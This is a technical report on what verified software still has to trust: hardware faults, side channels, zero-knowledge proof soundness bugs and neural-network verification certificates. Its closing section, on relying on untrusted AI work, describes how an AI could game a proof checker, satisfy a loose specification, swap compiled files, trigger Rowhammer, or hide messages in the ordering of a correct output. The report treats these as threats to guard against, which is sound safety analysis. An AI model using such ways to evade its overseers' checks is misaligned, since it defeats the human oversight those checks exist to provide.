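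Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The software used such calculations for file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost them. The same core computed some other powers correctly. Rerunning a proof checker on another machine guards against a defective core and takes little effort, much less than rerunning a whole data centre's work.

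Memory can fail too, when heat, radiation or a defect flips a stored bit. A random flip will usually crash a proof checker, but an attacker can arrange memory so that a flip is more likely to be useful. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel wrote a Java program that filled memory with references to objects, arranged so that almost any flipped bit would make a reference of one type point to an object of another. This broke Java's type safety and allowed the program to take control. They flipped bits by heating the memory chips with a lamp, and a single flip was enough about 70% of the time. LCF kernels rely on type safety to keep code from forging theorems, so in principle they are open to the same kind of attack.

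Software alone can also flip bits. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused errors in 110 of 129 memory modules by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. This effect is now called *Rowhammer*. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, which makes accidents and attacks less likely to corrupt data, but it cannot repair every combination of errors.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof in Isabelle, publish the assumptions behind their guarantee. The original 2009 proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and assumed the following:

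- The C compiler is correct.
- About 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware properly.
- The hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or trustworthy.

The team has since removed the first assumption for some processors. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein built a tool that proves, function by function, that GCC's machine code matches the verified C code. Monniaux and Boulmé report that Gernot Heiser, who led seL4's design, considers this safer than using CompCert. CompCert's proof is in a different logic, and its definition of C might not match the one in the seL4 proof, so the two proofs might not fit together even if both are correct.

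### Timing and other side channels

Even if all of these layers worked perfectly, a verified program could still leak a secret, because most proofs cover only a program's results. A *side channel* is anything else an observer can measure, such as running time, power use or traces left in shared hardware.

A program might compare a guess with an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stop at the first difference. It meets the specification "return true exactly when the two are equal". But it runs slightly longer when more of the initial letters are right, so an attacker can find the letters one by one. That takes at most 8 · 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26^8, or about 209 billion. A program that always compares all eight letters returns the same results and does not leak in this way, so a proof about results cannot distinguish the two programs.

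Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, in which secrets never influence which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. To prove this property, researchers extend the machine model so that each step also produces a record of the branch taken and the addresses accessed. If leak(p, s) is the whole record for public input p and secret s, the requirement is

leak(p, s₁) = leak(p, s₂) for every p, s₁ and s₂

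The compiler can undo this work. Programmers often choose between two values without a branch by combining them with a mask of all ones or all zeros. A compiler may recognise the pattern and replace it with a branch, which is often faster and gives the same result. This is correct compilation, because neither the C standard nor CompCert's original theorem treats time as observable behaviour. In 2024, Antoon Purnal showed that Clang did this to a widely used implementation of ML-KEM's predecessor, Kyber, and recovered a secret key from the timing. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has the same exposure and offers no proof of side-channel resistance for the compiled program.

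In 2020, Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved that a modified CompCert compiles constant-time source code into constant-time assembly. The proof models leakage as a record of branches and memory addresses, so it doesn't rule out timing leaks on processors that divide some numbers faster than others. Several Kyber implementations had this problem in 2023 because they divided secret numbers by 3,329.

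*Spectre*, made public in January 2018, exploits speculative execution, which most machine models leave out. Processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing that path before evaluating the condition. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but any data the path loaded stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.

Suppose a program reads item i of a list only after checking that i is within the list. An attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests an i far outside the list. The processor reads a secret and uses it to choose what to load next. It then cancels both steps, but the second load leaves a trace in the cache, and the attacker can work out the secret by measuring access times.

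One could prove that this program never reads outside the list, and the proof would be correct in a model where instructions run strictly in order, because the forbidden read does not occur in that model. Isolation proofs for operating systems have the same limit. seL4's developers state that their confidentiality proof holds only for the channels in its model, which leaves out timing.

Researchers have responded with models that include the processor's wrong guesses. *Spectector*, a tool that Marco Guarnieri and colleagues presented in 2020, tries to prove that a program leaks no more with speculation than without it. It found leaks that remained after compilers added protection against Spectre. Such proofs depend on how closely the model matches the processor, and manufacturers publish few details of how their processors guess.

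With *time protection*, the operating system removes the shared traces instead. Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Heiser built a version for seL4 in 2019. It gives each security domain its own part of the shared cache, clears the core's private caches and predictors before switching domains, and makes every switch take the same time. Some leaks remained because certain processors had internal state that software could not clear. In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues proved that the approach works for an abstract model of an operating system, assuming that the system can either partition or clear every piece of shared state. A commercial chip's manufacturer would have to confirm that the chip satisfies this assumption.

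### How the proved parts compare

The locations of the bugs in this list support the case for verification. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith, and by early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. Csmith had produced 281 bug reports for the GCC and LLVM compilers. Its designers had aimed it at the optimising stage, which CompCert's proof covers, so the absence of wrong-code bugs cannot be due to Csmith testing other parts of the compiler.

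In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems they studied. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is striking because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

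Bhargavan gives figures for HACL\*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and it also has 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice had to correct a specification. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C. This is a maintainer's own account, but it fits the pattern in CompCert and the distributed systems.

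The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for the value of proofs. Its fuzzers mainly detected crashes and memory faults, which Lean's ordinary safety checks already prevent in most code. They might have failed to detect a file that decompressed to the wrong contents. And libcrux shows that the advantage depends on someone running the proofs.

Since the remaining faults are mostly in the parts around the verified code, testing can focus there. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only those parts, for example by giving the verifier an incorrect program to see whether it is rejected. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

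## Missing constraints and other soundness bugs in zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone use the result of a computation without trusting the compiler or chip that produced it. The *prover* runs the computation and attaches a short proof that the result is correct. The *verifier* checks the proof, usually much faster than it could repeat the computation. The proof doesn't reveal the prover's private inputs. In cryptography, "verifier" means the program that checks such a proof, not one that analyses a system.

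A private cryptocurrency can use zero-knowledge proofs to let a payer show that they own an unspent coin without revealing which one. Other blockchains use the same methods to compress many transactions into one proof, often without needing the privacy. These systems hold a lot of money, so people have searched them hard for soundness bugs.

### Soundness up to a small probability

A logically sound verifier never accepts a false claim. *Cryptographic soundness* is weaker and means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. For most short proofs, it holds only against provers with limited computing power. False statements usually have proofs that the verifier would accept, but finding one should take an impractical amount of work, such as 2^128 steps.

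The calculations take place in a *finite field*. A small example is the integers modulo 7, which are the numbers 0 to 6, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 7, so 3 · 5 = 15 = 1.

Proof systems encode a whole computation in polynomials so that a few random checks cover every step. Suppose a prover falsely claims that x² and x + 6 are equal for every x modulo 7. The verifier picks a random x and compares the two. They agree at x = 3, where both are 2, and at x = 5, where both are 4, so the false claim passes two times in seven. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With a degree of a million and a modulus near 2^255, a false claim passes with a chance of at most about one in 2^235.

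### Assigning a value and constraining it

Before anyone can prove that a program ran correctly, a developer or compiler has to express it as polynomial equations called *constraints*, which together form a *circuit*. The prover's software computes a value for every variable, and the proof shows that the prover knows values that satisfy the equations, but not how the prover chose them. If the software computes a value correctly but no equation enforces it, a cheating prover can run different software and use another value.

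A test for zero illustrates the difference. The output should be 1 if the input is 0, and 0 otherwise. Modulo 7, the formula 1 − in⁶ would do this, but with a 255-bit modulus the power takes hundreds of multiplications. Developers therefore let the prover supply a helper value, inv:

out = 1 − in · inv
in · out = 0

For the input 3, an honest prover sets inv to 5. Since 3 · 5 = 1, the output is 0. For the input 0, the first equation gives an output of 1 whatever inv is.

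If the developer leaves out the second equation, a dishonest prover with the input 3 can set inv to 0, which makes the output 1 and falsely proves that 3 is zero. The second equation would have prevented this, because 3 · 1 is not 0. Honest users would never notice the omission, since their software always sets inv to 5 for this input.

A circuit is *under-constrained* if it admits solutions its developer did not intend. This is a failure of premise 1. The proof is valid and the equations have a solution, but the equations don't express what the developer meant.

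A single wrong operator can leave out a constraint. In Circom, a popular language for writing circuits, one operator only assigns a value, while a similar one also adds the constraint. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a 2019 bug in Circom's library, caused by using a plain assignment, that could have let someone drain Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from.

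### What auditors have found

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly in security audits. They sorted them by layer:

| Layer | Role | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | expresses the computation as equations | 99 |
| Frontend | compiles the circuit for the proof system | 6 |
| Backend | produces and checks proofs | 23 |
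| Integration | connects the proof to the application | 13 |

Missing constraints accounted for 95 of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities, or two-thirds of all 141 vulnerabilities in the collection. In 32 cases, developers mistranslated ordinary program logic into equations. In 25, they left an input unchecked, sometimes because they expected other code to check it, and in 14, they assigned a value without constraining it. Across all layers, 124 of the 141 vulnerabilities threatened soundness.

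These proportions partly reflect what clients paid auditors to examine, and many of the reports include no working exploit. The low frontend count may be misleading. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a tool that tests the compilers and standard libraries of zero-knowledge languages by inserting false values. Most of the soundness bugs it found this way were again missing constraints. Such a bug in a compiler can turn a developer's correct circuit into an under-constrained one.

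### Four years of possible counterfeiting

The cryptocurrency Zcash keeps private coins in "pools". To spend a coin, the owner publishes a *nullifier*, a number computed from the coin and a secret key. A coin should always give the same nullifier, so the network can reject a second attempt to spend it without identifying the coin.

The circuit for the Orchard pool must therefore check that the prover used the right key. Each address has its own point on an elliptic curve. The circuit multiplies that point by a number derived from the key and compares the result with a value in the coin's address. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit used many copies of the point during the multiplication. One constraint forced the copies to equal one another, but nothing forced them to equal the address's actual point.

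With ordinary numbers, the check might be "key · 2 = 10", which only the key 5 satisfies. If the prover can replace the 2 with a 1, the wrong key 10 also passes. In Orchard, each wrong key produced a new nullifier, so a dishonest prover could have spent the same coin repeatedly. The fix copies the real point into the calculation with a function that also adds a constraint.

The bug was live from May 2022. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found it on May 29, 2026, during a targeted review with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Within five days, developers had suspended Orchard payments and restarted them with a corrected circuit.

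Nobody can tell from the cryptography whether someone had already exploited the bug, because a forged nullifier looks just like an honest one and the proof hides everything else that could distinguish them. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, consider earlier exploitation unlikely because the bug had escaped years of expert scrutiny and few people could have found it. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on people's abilities rather than cryptographic evidence.

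Zcash has one independent check, the *turnstile*, which prevents more value from leaving a pool than entered it. In late July 2026, developers opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, and coins moving there from Orchard have to pass through the turnstile. This protects the total supply, but the turnstile cannot distinguish counterfeit coins from genuine ones. If 100 coins entered Orchard and someone forged 20 more, the first 100 to leave will pass and the last 20 will be stuck, even if those 20 are genuine. Galaxy, a financial company, describes any counterfeit coins as permanently quarantined, which is true of the total supply but not of individual coins.

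### A missing check in a virtual machine's library

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) lets developers prove that a program ran correctly without writing equations for it. Its circuit describes a processor, so the same circuit works for any program compiled for that processor. A bug in the circuit therefore endangers every application that uses the zkVM, and a program can still have bugs of its own even if the circuit is correct.

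*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports a critical bug in a library for programs that run on the zkVM OpenVM. The library checks equations about *pairings*, an operation on elliptic-curve points that many digital signatures and proof systems rely on. The last step of the check raises a number f to a huge power and tests whether the result is 1. To save work, the library let the prover supply helper values to show that the result would be 1.

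A small analogue uses arithmetic modulo 13 and asks whether f⁴ = 1. This holds exactly when f is a cube, so for f = 8 the prover can supply c = 2, and the program only has to confirm that c³ = f. Suppose a faster version also accepts a scaling factor s and checks

c³ = f · s

This is safe if the program accepts only values of s for which s⁴ = 1, such as 1 and 12. Without that restriction, the prover can get any f accepted. For example, the claim is false for f = 2, because 2⁴ = 16 = 3. But s = 7 and c = 1 still pass, because 2 · 7 = 14 = 1.

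OpenVM's library similarly failed to check that the scaling factor belonged to a smaller field within the one it was using, so an attacker could have forged any pairing equation. The zkVM itself worked properly and would have correctly proved that a faulty program ran. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed the bug (CVE-2026-46669).

An AI auditor called zkao found the bug after more than nine and a half hours of scanning. Simpler set-ups with general-purpose models had labelled several earlier findings critical or high, but none were exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham's company, zkSecurity, makes zkao, so their comparison also advertises their own product. However, OpenVM's developers agreed that the bug was critical.

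### Errors in the proof system

Zcash had an earlier counterfeiting flaw, in the mathematics of its first proof system. Ariel Gabizon found it on March 1, 2018, while tidying up slides for a conference talk the next day, according to Hackett (2019) in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. The procedure for generating the system's public parameters also produced some extra values. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), a cheating prover could use them to turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. This was a failure of premise 2, so even a faultless implementation would have had the same problem. Exploiting this flaw would also have left no trace. Only four people knew about it until an upgrade removed it that October, according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

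Other backends implement a sound method incorrectly, which is a failure of premise 3. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier whose final equation used four values that describe the circuit. The verifier took these values from the prover's proof without checking them against the trusted description. A dishonest prover could choose values that made the equation balance, and so create unlimited amounts of the cryptocurrency DUSK.

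Many implementation errors involve the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. In the polynomial example, the verifier chose x after the prover had named both polynomials. People who check a published proof can't choose x themselves, so the prover calculates it by hashing everything it has committed to so far. A good hash is unpredictable enough to replace a random choice.

The hash must cover the whole statement. If it covers x² but not the second polynomial, and gives x = 3, a cheating prover can then choose x + 6 as the second polynomial, because both polynomials equal 9 at x = 3. In 2022, Trail of Bits disclosed faulty versions of the Fiat-Shamir transform in several proof systems and named the problem "Frozen Heart". Chaliasos and colleagues trace it to incomplete descriptions in the original papers, which programmers had implemented faithfully. zkSecurity (2025) found a subtler mistake in the Solana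 blockchain's confidential transfer program, which mishandled challenges that the prover generates.

Even a correct transform gives a cheating prover more chances. The prover gets only one attempt per conversation with a live verifier, but when computing the hash offline, they can keep changing the proof until a favourable x comes up. An error probability of one in 2^40 might be tolerable with a live verifier, but it is far too high when the prover can retry offline.

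### Proving false statements with a standard protocol

Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function. A real hash is a short program that other programs can run. Cryptographers had long known that this difference makes some protocols insecure, but they had deliberately designed all the known examples to fail.

In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked GKR, a standard protocol for proving that a circuit produces a given output. Their circuit contains a copy of the hash function that generates the verifier's challenge, so it can calculate the challenge and make a false claim hold at the one point the verifier checks. They also showed how to take any circuit and any desired output, and build a circuit that behaves the same way but can be "proved" to produce that output.

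Schneier on Security calls the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and expects no practical attacks. That is persuasive when an honest developer writes the program, since nobody would include such a mechanism by accident. It is less reassuring when the prover also supplies the program, as the company supplies the network in Zombori and colleagues' scenario. Testing the program's outputs would not reveal the alteration, because the altered circuit behaves exactly like the original.

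### Thefts that needed no missing constraint

The first known exploits of live systems involved much simpler mistakes. Groth16, a widely used proof system, needs a *trusted setup*, in which participants generate random public parameters and destroy the secrets behind them. In early 2026, people noticed that two services, Veil and Foom, had skipped the last step of this setup. Two parameters that should have been independent still had the same placeholder value, which let anyone forge proofs. According to zkSecurity, an attacker took 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,000, from Veil. Friendly hackers withdrew about $1.4 million from Foom before a thief could.

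A larger theft followed in June, when an attacker took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a service for private transactions. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch between the transactions that the proof covered and those that the contract carried out. This mismatch resembles premise 4. The developers had retired the service in 2023 and given up their power to change the contract, so they couldn't fix the flaw.

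None of these exploits used an under-constrained circuit, although missing constraints dominate the audit reports. This doesn't show that attackers ignore missing constraints, because these thefts became known when money visibly disappeared, whereas counterfeiting in a private pool could go unnoticed.

### Searching for a second solution

Picus, a tool for finding under-constrained circuits, looks for two solutions with the same inputs but different outputs. If no such pair exists, the inputs determine the output. Without its second equation, the zero test is under-constrained because the input 3 has one solution with output 0 and another with output 1.

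A uniquely determined output can still be wrong. If the developer had written only out = 1 − in, the input 3 would always give 5 modulo 7, so the circuit would pass a uniqueness check. Finding this mistake requires a specification of what the circuit should do.

*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six automatic tools on 70 real bugs in Circom circuits. Together, the tools found 32 of the bugs (45.7%) when run on the isolated faulty code. On complete projects, they found only 11 of the 56 bugs whose projects still compiled (19.6%). Each run had a ten-minute limit, so some tools might do better with more time.

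When run on isolated code, the tools caught all six cases in which a developer had assigned a value without constraining it, but none of the six flaws in a circuit's design. Civer, which uses a solver, found 20 bugs but stopped with an error on 26 others and ran out of time on 14. Circomspect, a *static analyser* that looks for suspicious patterns in source code, never ran out of time but found only one bug. Kolozyan and colleagues did not measure false alarms systematically, though they noticed many from Circomspect. These tools are still worth running because they find serious bugs with little effort, but a clean result on a large project is weak evidence that it has no bugs.

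zkVMs need different tools because their circuits check a long record of a program's execution. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes a tool that narrows down ranges of values until it finds two acceptable records. In its introductory example, a faulty circuit accepts both 4 and 7 as the result for the inputs 3 and 1. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) instead changes values in a genuine record and tests whether the equations still hold. It missed 12 known bugs that depend on how several components interact.

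### Circuits with machine-checked proofs

Developers can use a proof assistant to prove the stronger property that every solution of the equations corresponds to a correct execution. For a zkVM, a formal description of RISC-V, an open processor design, usually defines correct execution. Kolozyan and colleagues found such proofs for many zkVMs, but found no zkVM that had been verified from end to end.

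Formal verification still leaves substantial gaps. A zkVM splits its equations among separate circuits for operations such as addition and memory, and another mechanism must ensure that they all describe the same execution. OpenVM's proofs assume that this mechanism is sound. For ZKsync Era, a system that compresses Ethereum transactions, researchers proved that the verifier matches its specification, but nobody had proved that the specification is sound.

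Most of these projects also trust a tool that copies the equations into the proof assistant. If the tool added an equation that the real circuit lacks, the proof would succeed and the real circuit would still be under-constrained. Proofs can also become outdated, since some zkVMs have several releases a year. Several of the published proofs cover code that is already obsolete. The zkVM RISC Zero runs Picus in its routine automated checks, which gives a weaker guarantee but keeps it current.

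AI has made the stronger proofs easier to produce. Axiom used an agent to prove in Lean that its circuits for two standard hash functions, Keccak and SHA-2, meet their specifications. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and a comparator checked that the agent had not altered the statements. Axiom acknowledges that the result still depends on the specifications and on the tool that extracted the circuits. Reviewing those is a much smaller task than reviewing every equation in a hash circuit, and such proofs seem to be the best available defence against the most common kind of bug.

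### Proofs that a neural network produced an output

A company can use the same methods to prove that a particular network produced an answer, without revealing the network's weights. It publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights but hides them, and proves that weights matching the commitment give this output for this input. The customer still learns the network's architecture, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

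Finite fields have no floating-point numbers, so the proof is about a fixed-point version of the network. They also have no natural notion of "negative", which makes ReLU neurons awkward. Modulo 7, one can let 4, 5 and 6 stand for −3, −2 and −1. A circuit can then compute the output y of a neuron with input x using a helper value z:

y − z = x
y · z = 0
y and z are both between 0 and 3

For x = −2, the only solution is y = 0 and z = 2, which gives the correct output of 0. Without the range limits, y = −2 and z = 0 also satisfy the equations. For x = 3, the prover could also choose y = 0 and z = −3. A dishonest prover could therefore switch any neuron on or off. In the two-neuron classifier at (1, 0), switching both neurons off changes the score from 1 to −1 and the label from A to B, and the proof would still pass.

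Range limits add to the computation a proof requires, so developers have a reason to remove them. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) examines ezkl and zkml, two tools that convert neural networks into circuits, for checks that other constraints already imply. These checks can be removed safely, but if a check only looks redundant, removing it leaves the circuit under-constrained.

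Even if the circuit is perfect, the committed weights may be bad. A company could commit to weights that make most of the computation trivial, a problem that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) raises for language models. The proof would be valid, but the customer would pay for a large model and get the work of a tiny one. To rule this out, someone has to evaluate the model and confirm that the evaluated weights match the commitment.

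If the weights are private, customers can't detect a forged proof either, because they can't rerun the network and the forged proof passes the same check as an honest one. An auditor with access to the weights could rerun the network on a random sample of inputs. If 1% of the outputs were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the company had forged a single important output, such as the result of a safety test, the sample would probably miss it.

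When someone discovers a missing constraint, all earlier proofs from that circuit lose their value as evidence, including those that were generated honestly. A company that has kept its inputs and weights can prove the old outputs again with a corrected circuit. Customers who expect to rely on such proofs for years should require the company to keep those records.

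## What a minimal trusted base for AI verification would contain

A machine-checked proof might let people rely on the work of an AI they don't trust, much as a zero-knowledge proof lets customers rely on a computation by a company they don't trust. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, an AI could deliver a program together with a proof that it is safe. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases much of its case for controllable AI on this difference in difficulty.

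Murray already works in a similar way. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the Rocq proofs of his rounding bound. He audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. No kernel checks the Python certifier, which AI also wrote.

### Five conditions for relying on untrusted work

Suppose an AI delivers a program that sorts customer records, with a proof that it is correct. A user can rely on the program if five conditions hold:

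- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The specification expresses what the user needs.
- The program that runs is the one the proof is about.
- The compiler and the machine behave as the proof assumes.
- The program has no harmful effects that the proof's model leaves out.

The last condition goes beyond the five premises in the first section. It matters more here because an untrusted author may deliberately look for such effects.

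The AI that writes a proof may understand the checker's weaknesses better than the checker's maintainers do, and it can keep trying proofs on a private copy until the checker accepts an invalid one. A low error rate is therefore little protection. A correctness proof for the checker, like con-leche's, protects better because it holds however many times the AI tries. Of the five conditions, this one is the closest to being met.

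The specification is harder to get right. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order". Adding "and contains exactly the same records as the input" closes that loophole, but for more complicated tasks, nobody can be sure of having closed them all. Users can write the specification before the AI starts work, then test it with deliberately bad programs. If the empty-list program passes, the specification is too weak. This finds only the loopholes that somebody thought to test, and it doesn't help when nobody knows how to write a specification at all, as with "gives good medical advice".

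An untrusted author could also supply harmless source code with a compiled file that does something else. Users can avoid this by compiling the checked source themselves and recording the hash of the result. An AI agent that writes and runs new programs as it works is harder to control. Someone would have to check every program before it runs, which is practical only if checking is fast and the agent has no other way to run code.

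An untrusted author can also search for programs that cause hardware faults. For example, a correct sorting program could include memory accesses that trigger Rowhammer. A user can make this harder by accepting only high-level source code, compiling it with a verified compiler such as CakeML's, and isolating the program with seL4. These measures reduce the AI's control over the machine, but they do not prove that a commercial chip is safe from every such program.

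A correct output can still carry a hidden message. If ten records have the same sort key, the program can put them in 3,628,800 different orders, all of which meet the specification. Its choice of order can encode 21 bits, enough to leak part of a password. Requiring tied records to stay in their original order prevents this. Each input then has exactly one correct output, so a correct output can't carry a message, although the running time still could.

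That remedy is not available for an AI that writes advice, because a question has many acceptable answers and the product's purpose is to influence the reader. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since people can use a theorem without reading its proof. The argument for small checkers is therefore strong for theorems and for programs whose outputs the specification fully determines, and it weakens as the AI gets more freedom in what it can output.

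### Small checkers and trustworthy checkers

People who recommend a "small" checker may mean one with few lines of code, simple rules, many reviewers, or a correctness proof. Checkers often have some of these properties but not others.

A short program is quicker to read but can still have exploitable faults. Leino and colleagues' robustness certifier had three, though it did only a few multiplications per image. Simple rules make it easier to judge whether a method is right and to write a second checker for it. Wide use and review mostly catch the mistakes that honest users run into, as the bugs in Z3 show.

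A correctness proof is the strongest of the four, provided that its statement is short enough to review, and size matters most for the parts that have no proof. The proof also has a trusted base. Tobler and colleagues proved their replacement certifier correct in Dafny, which relies on Z3 to check proofs, so the guarantee for a small program depends on a solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

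### Certificates from the Marabou verifier

A neural-network verifier is too large and changes too often to prove correct easily. It can instead produce a certificate for each "true" verdict, as SAT solvers do. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

A small example is the function y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. To prove that y never reaches 1.5, Marabou assumes that it does and looks for a contradiction. It considers two cases for the first neuron:

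- If the neuron is on, x is at least 0 and the neuron outputs x, which is at most 1. The second neuron's input, −x, is at most 0, so that neuron outputs 0. Therefore y is at most 1.
- If the neuron is off, x is at most 0 and the neuron outputs 0. The second neuron's input is at most 1, so its output is too. Therefore y is at most 1.

The certificate is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split the problem into cases. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear equations and bounds into a contradiction. Steps that derive a bound on a neuron's output from a bound on its input, or the reverse, are not linear, so the certificate lists them separately as lemmas. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the multipliers produce a contradiction.

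Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Writing certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, with the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs switched off. The certificates for 113 "true" verdicts had 1.46 million branch ends, and 77 of these failed the check. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, which showed that Marabou's verdicts were right even though some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

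Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts writing the certificate, so a bug in this preprocessing could produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

Certificates can also become very large. When Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, ran 180 ACAS Xu problems with 16 gigabytes of memory each, 57 ran out of memory. They then made Marabou discard lemmas that its final contradictions didn't need:

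| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps in a certificate | 302,021 | 52,890 |
| Average checking time | 66 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Problems solved, out of 180 | 123 | 148 |
| Problems that ran out of memory | 57 | 11 |

Verification took about 11% longer. The tests included every competition benchmark on which the proof-writing version of Marabou runs reasonably well, and the largest network had 1,750 neurons.

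Better engineering can shorten many certificates, but probably not all. Since the verification problem is NP-complete, a method that always produced short certificates for the absence of violations would prove that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Developers can avoid the worst cases by training networks that are easy to verify. The networks that Tobler and colleagues certified need only a few numbers per layer as evidence, because training kept their Lipschitz constants small.

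### A checker with a proved core

The original checker for Marabou's certificates is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, and Isac and colleagues proposed simply trusting it. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic.

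Desmartin and colleagues proved that suitable multipliers rule out a solution, that the "on" and "off" cases cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's lemma rules for ReLU neurons are valid. They did not combine these results into a single theorem stating that any certificate the checker accepts is correct, and left that for future work.

On 90 problems about a robot-navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds on average, and the C++ version took 0.05 seconds. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of it to data structures that made the proofs easier, and they expect other structures to make the checker faster. A 2,000-fold slowdown is tolerable for a certificate that someone checks once before a product ships, as long as the network is this small.

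These certificates are about the network as an exact function, so even a fully verified checker would give only real-arithmetic soundness.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library designed to narrow the gap between the verified network and the running one. The library uses a single definition of the network for both training and verification. That definition can work with exact real numbers, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. *TorchLean* also lists what the proofs don't cover, including graphics-processor code and the chip's own floating-point operations.

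TorchLean's own methods established robustness on 6 of 30 problems from an MNIST network. An external program running α-CROWN, a stronger bounding method, established it on 13, but its results count only once Lean has checked them. The program that did the checking in Lean used the machine's ordinary floating-point numbers, so the 6 results depend on Lean's compiler and on rounding that the kernel could not verify.

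The bit-by-bit model avoids this problem but is extremely slow. In one test, a step in designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in the model, about 80,000 times as long.

Lean has since narrowed the gap. Its floating-point types used to have no definition in its logic, so the kernel could prove almost nothing about them. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), version 4.33.0 defines them, and the kernel can now prove, for instance, that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in double precision. Compiled programs still use the chip's own instructions. Lean's developers tested the definition against those instructions on a standard set of cases but did not prove that the two always agree. They describe the definition as a basis for a floating-point library, not a full library.

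### The trusted parts of one robustness claim

These tools cover different parts of the trusted base. Consider the claim that no image within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 of a given MNIST image gets a different label when a particular network runs in single precision. (The claim names the precision, as Szász and colleagues recommend.)

| Trusted item | Status today | Tool or method |
|---|---|---|
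| Statement | People must judge it | Reading the formal definition of robustness |
| Arithmetic model | The error bound is proved, but its match with the machine is only tested | Murray's theorem in Rocq, plus tests of the machine's arithmetic |
| Checker | Proved for exact arithmetic but not for single precision | Tobler and colleagues' certifier for the first, Murray's unverified program for the second |
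| Logic | Assumed to be consistent | Models in set theory give good reasons to believe it |
| File identity | Checked | A cryptographic hash |
| Inference code | Usually tested, though a proof is feasible for a short C program | Comparison with a reference, or a program verifier |
| Compiler | Proved for C, usually assumed for graphics processors | CompCert |
| Chip | Assumed | A second machine and error-correcting memory reduce the risk |
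| Sensor preprocessing | Resizing and scaling can be verified, while the camera is assumed to work | Adding the linear steps to the network as an extra layer |

No one has yet combined the proved items into one theorem. The proofs use several systems whose definitions may not match, as with seL4 and CompCert. Rocq looks like the best place to start, because Murray's theorem and CompCert's proof are both written in it. Someone could write the certifier and the network's code in plain C, prove both correct in Rocq and run them on an ordinary processor. That would be slow, but an MNIST network is small enough that speed wouldn't matter much. The user would still have to trust the theorem's statement, Rocq's logic and kernel, the unverified steps around CompCert, the chip and the camera.

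### How far this is from frontier models

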